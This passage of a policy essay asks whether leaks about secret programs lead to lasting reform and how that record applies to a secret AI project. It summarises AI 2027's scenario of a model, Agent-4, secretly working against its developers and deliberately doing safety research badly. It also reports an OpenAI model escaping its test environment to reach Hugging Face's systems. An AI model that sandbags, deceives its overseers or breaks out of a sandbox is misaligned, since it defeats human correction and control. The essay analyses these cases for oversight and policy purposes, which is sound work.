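The middle of this range is a little over three years, by which time most people had stopped following the story. Vetoes caused some of the delay. The first President Bush, for example, vetoed an earlier version of the Iran–Contra law in 1990. Each issue needed something besides public anger to keep it under consideration, such as a committee with staff, a lawsuit or an expiry date. Congress can act much faster when it is frightened, as it did when it passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the September 11 attacks.

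The two quickest reforms also had proposals already available. McCain based his on an existing manual. The Senate had approved a stricter test for Section 215 in 2005, then dropped most of it in talks with the House. Both cases fit Kingdon's theory, but they were chosen with hindsight and would fit many other theories too.

### What a few famous cases can prove

The table lists disclosures that became famous, and some became famous because reform followed. Few people would remember Hersh's story of December 1974 if Congress had ignored it. A sample chosen this way exaggerates how often leaks change the law. Agencies sent the Justice Department 594 leak referrals between 2009 and 2019, but Snowden's is the only leak from those years that clearly led Congress to ban a program. However, several referrals could concern the same story, and most probably exposed nothing that needed reform.

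A table of statutes also leaves out successes that did not result in a law. J. Edgar Hoover closed COINTELPRO because he feared exposure, and the CIA shut its prison in Thailand partly because a newspaper knew where it was. Johnson's list of shocks has a similar problem, as he says he chose the ones he considered most significant.

Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, but the table has only eleven rows. Two of these cases come from the same leak, nine come from one country after 1970, and the later cases depended on courts and committees that resulted from the earlier ones. No statistical method could separate the effects of the conditions from so little data. The link between reform, illegality and official inquiries was also found in these cases, so the same cases can't confirm it.

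A few cases can disprove a claim that something always or never happens, because one clear exception is enough. Vanunu's photographs show that undeniable evidence is not enough to produce lasting reform, and the Detainee Treatment Act shows that Congress sometimes protects foreigners as well as Americans. But the cases cannot show how likely a leak is to produce lasting reform. Estimating that would require listing every leak about a secret program in a fixed period, including the forgotten ones, and following each for ten years.

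## How far the record applies to a secret AI project

An argument that applies this record to artificial intelligence has five steps:

1. A government that backed a very advanced AI project would keep it secret.
2. Some of the people working on it would find evidence of misalignment, meaning that the AI system was pursuing goals its developers did not intend.
3. One of them would leak the evidence, and the public would be outraged.
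4. Officials would respond as they did to earlier leaks, by disputing the story, hunting for the source and restricting access.
5. Legislators would rein in the project, or fail to, for the same reasons as before.

Each step assumes the earlier ones, so the whole sequence can be unlikely even if each step is fairly likely. If each had an 80% chance of holding once the previous ones had, all five would hold only about a third of the time. Nobody knows the real chances, and some steps could hold while others fail. The record could be a good guide to how officials would behave in the first weeks but not to what Congress would do afterwards.

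### The leak in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a leak from a secret AI project in a detailed, month-by-month scenario. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, works under a Defense Department contract and keeps its best models to itself. In September 2027, its safety researchers write a memo arguing that the newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. Somebody leaks the memo to the *New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and foreign leaders demand a pause, including allies who had seen only obsolete models. The White House sets up a committee of company and government representatives to oversee the project. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which the project slows down and one in which it races ahead.

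AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and on Daniel Kokotajlo's time as a researcher at OpenAI, but a scenario is not evidence that a leak would have these effects. Its account of reform resembles the historical pattern. In the scenario, the leak leads immediately to a contract rather than a law. The committee's members come from the company and the government, so nobody outside the project enforces the committee's decisions, and the arrangement would not count as lasting reform.

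### Fewer people who could leak

The claim that the government could run such a project in secret is the easiest part of the argument to accept. *The Orwell Card* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a Top Secret facility clearance and a $200 million military contract by early 2026. This was not a secret project like the one in the scenario, but the government could use the same arrangements for one. Large data centres are hard to hide, though the buildings reveal little about the models running inside them.

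It is less certain that anyone would leak, because an AI project might need few people if AI systems did much of the research. In *AI 2027*, the only Americans who know one model's full abilities are the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, and a few dozen officials. If each insider independently had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63% with 1,000 insiders but only about 10% with 100.

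The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and a project's managers would try to lower the actual rate. In the scenario, OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses staff who sympathise with AI safety concerns because it fears they might become whistleblowers, and the government later wiretaps employees. A leaker is also easier to identify in a smaller group. In Reality Winner's case, the FBI had to consider only six people.

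AI researchers may, however, be more willing to speak out than career intelligence staff. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Kokotajlo, who signed it, had risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to promise never to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. But someone who leaked from a classified project would risk prison.

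### Evidence that outsiders cannot easily read

The 2013 court order for Verizon's call records was easy to understand, but the memo in *AI 2027* relies on subtler evidence. When researchers add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been putting some effort into doing that work badly. Probes, tools for detecting patterns inside a model, also pick up signs of deception. But the probes sometimes raise false alarms, and the company's leaders can truthfully describe all the evidence as circumstantial.

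Even OpenBrain's own researchers disagree about what the warning signs mean. A leaked memo about those signs could give reporters a true story, but it could not prove that the model was dangerous. Outside experts would probably need to test the model to find out, and the managers of a secret project might not let them.

A memo warning of misalignment would mostly be a forecast, whereas the disclosures that led to reform concerned things officials had already done to identifiable people. Officials could reply that nobody had been hurt, and if they then repaired the system, the public might never learn whether the warning had been right. The two conditions that best matched reform in the earlier cases were illegality and an official inquiry with access to secret files. With a misalignment memo, it would be unclear what law anyone had broken. Congress could still hold an inquiry, but investigators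 would have to predict how the AI system would behave as well as establish what officials had done.

This difference may be smaller than it looks, because a misaligned system could do limited damage long before it caused a disaster. Sayidali and her co-authors describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a security evaluation, exploited a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That incident had an identifiable victim, and a person who did the same thing without permission might have committed a crime. Officials running a secret project could also break ordinary laws, for instance by lying to Congress about test results, and a leak exposing this would closely resemble the older cases.

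### Whistleblowing about risks that are still legal

People who warn about a secret AI project may also lack legal protection if the project has broken no law. American protections for private-sector workers generally cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and a warning about a dangerous but legal AI model usually falls outside them. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees.

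Senator Charles Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would apply that standard to people who work for AI companies. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed that the annual defence bill include nearly identical protections that also cover contractors. Sayidali and colleagues consider these the strongest proposals so far, though they wrote in August that gaps remained. Neither had become law by then.

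California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects employees' safety disclosures only when the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who feared losing control of a system could probably describe harm on that scale, but one who had noticed careless monitoring might not be able to. Late amendments also narrowed whom the law protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

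Better laws of this kind might reduce the need for leaks, because they would let employees warn the government before going to the press. They would offer much less help to someone who had already given a classified memo to a newspaper. Existing protections for intelligence staff exclude disclosures to the press, and Congress seems very unlikely to treat AI secrets more leniently.

### How officials would probably react

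The record of past leaks applies best to the first weeks after a leak from a secret AI project. Officials dispute stories, search for sources and restrict access because a leak embarrasses them and threatens their other secrets, and they would have those motives whatever the technology. Prosecutors would also have little trouble applying the Espionage Act to secrets about a military AI model.

A leak about a secret AI project also seems likely to anger the public, though it might change few minds. The Pentagon Papers mainly confirmed what most Americans already thought about the Vietnam War, and in *AI 2027* the public already distrusts AI when the memo leaks.

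A dispute between Anthropic and the US government suggests that officials could respond to an AI company's disclosures by cutting off its government business, an option they did not have against Daniel Ellsberg. Early in 2026 the company publicly refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

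Anthropic sued, and in March Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Lee and colleagues stress that the military had praised Anthropic while the same restrictions applied, and that the difference in 2026 was the publicity. Lin ruled against the government again in August.

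The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of a parallel designation under another statute (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 25 September it ruled two to one that the Pentagon had enough evidence to think the restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request.

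Nobody leaked anything in this dispute, and a military buyer has good reason to want software that follows instructions. But if the September ruling stands, a company working on a secret project will know that it can lose government business by quarreling publicly with the Pentagon. Its managers would then have a commercial reason to keep safety concerns quiet, which might leave disclosure to individual employees.

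Foreign governments would protest, as they did in 2013, but might have little leverage. The European Union's main threats are fines and restricted access to its market, which matter to companies that sell their models in Europe, much as the data-transfer rulings did. A model that the US government kept for its own use would not enter that market, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national-security purposes.

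### Stopping the publication of AI research

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether the US government could classify AI research and block its publication. They conclude that an order blocking publication would be a classic prior restraint, so officials would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In the *Progressive* case, the government could point to a weapon whose power nobody doubted. AI had caused no comparable destruction, and they find no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even one to human existence.

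They focus mainly on research outside the government, which no agency currently has the power to classify. A state-backed project would be easier to protect, because officials can already classify information that the government controls or that contractors produce for it. But the Pentagon Papers case showed that a classification marking does not by itself entitle the government to an injunction against a newspaper.

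Much would depend on what leaked. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because people do not use trillions of numbers to exchange ideas. They think it probably does protect training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. Their view of algorithms relies partly on a 1996 ruling in which a federal judge treated an encryption program as protected speech, though that ruling does not bind other courts.

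| What leaks | Could a court stop publication? | Value to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| A memo about the system's behaviour | Probably not, unless it described secret methods | Usually small |
| Training methods | Only on proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm | Large, and lasting |
| Weights | More easily, if judges agree that they are not speech | A working copy of the system |

Someone who wanted to warn the public would need to leak only the memo. If a leaker released the weights as proof, other people could run the system without its developer's monitoring, and the leak might create the danger that the memo described. Officials would then have a far stronger claim of grave damage than they had against Ellsberg. They might also make that claim about a memo that revealed nothing useful, and outsiders would have trouble judging whether it was true.

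### Laws that take years

The fastest law in the earlier comparison passed 20 months after the public learned of the abuse. In *AI 2027*, AI systems take about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming humans at every task. A leak in the middle of that year would come too late for Congress to respond at its usual pace. But *AI 2027* also says the change could plausibly take up to five times as long, and five of the six laws compared passed in under five years. Whether Congress could respond in time therefore depends on a very uncertain forecast.

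After a law passed, an agency would still have to write the regulation. Mark and Scher set out the usual steps for an important one. The White House budget office may take up to 90 days to review the draft, the public then has 30 to 180 days to comment, and the office may take up to 90 more days to review the final version. With both reviews at their limits, these stages would take seven months to a year, not counting the time to write the rule. The agency might have to repeat much of this whenever the technology changed.

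The government can sometimes avoid these delays. The usual procedure exempts rules on military and foreign affairs and allows exceptions in emergencies, and Congress can waive most of the rest. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 audit in which about a third of federal rules had skipped advance notice. Legislators can also act quickly when they are frightened, as they did with the Patriot Act.

Some conditions for quick action are better than they were in 2013. Legislators have drafted bills before any leak. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on theirs. Everyone in the country would be a potential victim. The leading company's competitors might also become powerful allies of reformers. In *AI 2027*, they lobby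 for immediate regulation once they have fallen behind, but they fail because the leading company has the president's support.

If the dangerous period is short, lasting reform may also be the wrong thing to look for. A president could order a government project to stop using a model on the day of a leak. A successor could reverse the order, which is a serious weakness in a limit on surveillance but would hardly matter if engineers needed only a few months to test and repair the system. A short pause could do more good than a strict law passed three years later. But the pause would depend entirely on the president, who might be the project's main supporter.

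### From the Manhattan Project to the hydrogen bomb

The closest precedent for a secret, state-backed project to build a revolutionary technology is the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. Scientists began the secrecy before the United States entered the Second World War, when the physicist Leo Szilard and others held back papers that might have helped Germany, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists rejected graphite because of a faulty measurement and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

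In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. Officials classified it, and Truman apparently did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. None of the signatories took it to a newspaper, even though they thought the stakes were enormous. This is a reason to doubt that a dangerous project will always produce a leaker, though wartime loyalty and censorship discouraged leaks more than peacetime secrecy would.

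Truman himself revealed the project after Hiroshima, and Congress then argued about who should control atomic energy. The War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers sit on the new governing commission. Many of the project's scientists lobbied against it, and Senator Brien McMahon offered an alternative bill that called for civilian control. Truman signed a version of McMahon's bill, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946, less than a year after the public learned of the bomb.

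So Congress can create a system to control a new technology much faster than it restricted wiretapping. But in 1946 it was responding to an official announcement and to a weapon that had destroyed two cities, not to a disputed memo. The act transferred the program from the Army to a civilian commission without slowing it down. It also made secrecy stricter. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, legislators tightened the bill's rules on information, which became the basis of the "born secret" doctrine. Mark and Scher treat the act as a model for classifying AI research. It could equally be read as a warning that a public fight over control may leave the public knowing less.

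The act also harmed Britain, a partner in the wartime project, by largely ending the sharing of atomic information with other countries. In January 1947, British ministers secretly decided to build their own bomb. An ally excluded from an American AI project might likewise decide to start its own if it could afford the computers.

Congress could end the bulk collection of call records in 2015 without fearing that a rival would gain much from continuing its own. Officials defending an AI project would have a stronger argument against stopping. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading Chinese company is two months behind, and OpenBrain's executives warn that a pause could let it take the lead. The public could not check an estimate of that gap, and officials would have a motive to understate it, but the argument would be a serious one if the estimate was roughly right.

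A disclosure in 1949 shows how a rival can affect a government's response to a leak. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August, and American officials were secretly debating whether to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The government's main scientific advisers recommended against a crash program. On 1 November Senator Edwin Johnson, who had access to atomic secrets, let slip on television that scientists were working on one, apparently while arguing for stricter secrecy. The *Washington Post* reported the remark later that month.

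The public now knew about a dangerous project that experts opposed, and no one had yet built a hydrogen bomb. A leak about misaligned AI would create a similar situation. The disclosure increased the pressure on Truman to decide but did not stop the project. According to one account of his final meeting with advisers, he asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said there was no choice. He announced his decision to proceed on 31 January 1950.
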